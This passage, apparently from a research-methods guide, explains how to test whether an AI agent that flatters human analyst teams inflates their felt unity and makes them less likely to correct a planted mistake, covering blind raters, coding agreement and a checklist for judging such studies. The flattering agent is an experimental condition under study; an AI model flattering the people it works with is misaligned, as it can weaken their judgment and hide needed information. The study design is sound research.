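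Suppose 60 of the 80 teams with a plain agent correct the mistake, but only 44 of the 80 with a flattering one. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34. This would support the conclusion that the ratings were inflated, because people who felt more united were less likely to tell each other something they needed to know. Some analysts may have forgotten about the lorry, so the researcher should test their memory afterwards. She should then tell all participants about the planted mistake and the flattery.

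Outside raters provide another check, but only if they don't know how well the team did. According to *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect* (Martell, Guzzo and Willis, 1995), people who know that a group performed well or badly can misjudge how its members behaved. A rater who knows that a team chose correctly may remember a lively, open discussion that never happened.

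The raters should not know the condition either. The researcher can remove the agent's messages and the final choice from the transcripts before asking two people to rate how united the analysts seem. If flattered analysts call themselves more united but the raters see no difference, the analysts' own ratings are more likely to be inflated. The raters may still guess the condition from the analysts' replies, so the researcher should ask them to guess it and should report how often they were right.

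Raters also have to agree on what counts as mentioning a fact. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, two assistants independently coded ten videos until their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They then coded all 70 usable discussions, about 22 hours of video. A researcher with less time could code a random sample from each condition but would need to allow for the extra uncertainty.

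### A checklist for judging someone else's study

- **Comparison:** Did the researchers vary flattery while keeping the agent's information the same?
- **Task:** Was there a right answer, and did the team need information from several members to find it?
- **Referent:** Did people rate the whole team, the other people and the AI separately?
- **Timing:** Did they rate the team before learning the result?
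- **Respondents:** Did the researchers leave the AI's answers out and say how many people answered in each team?
- **Agreement:** Did they report agreement within teams and differences between teams, and explain what they did with divided teams?
- **Behaviour:** Did they measure coordination from a log, using raters who didn't know the condition or the result?
- **Precision:** If they report no change in coordination, is the confidence interval narrow enough to rule out one that matters?
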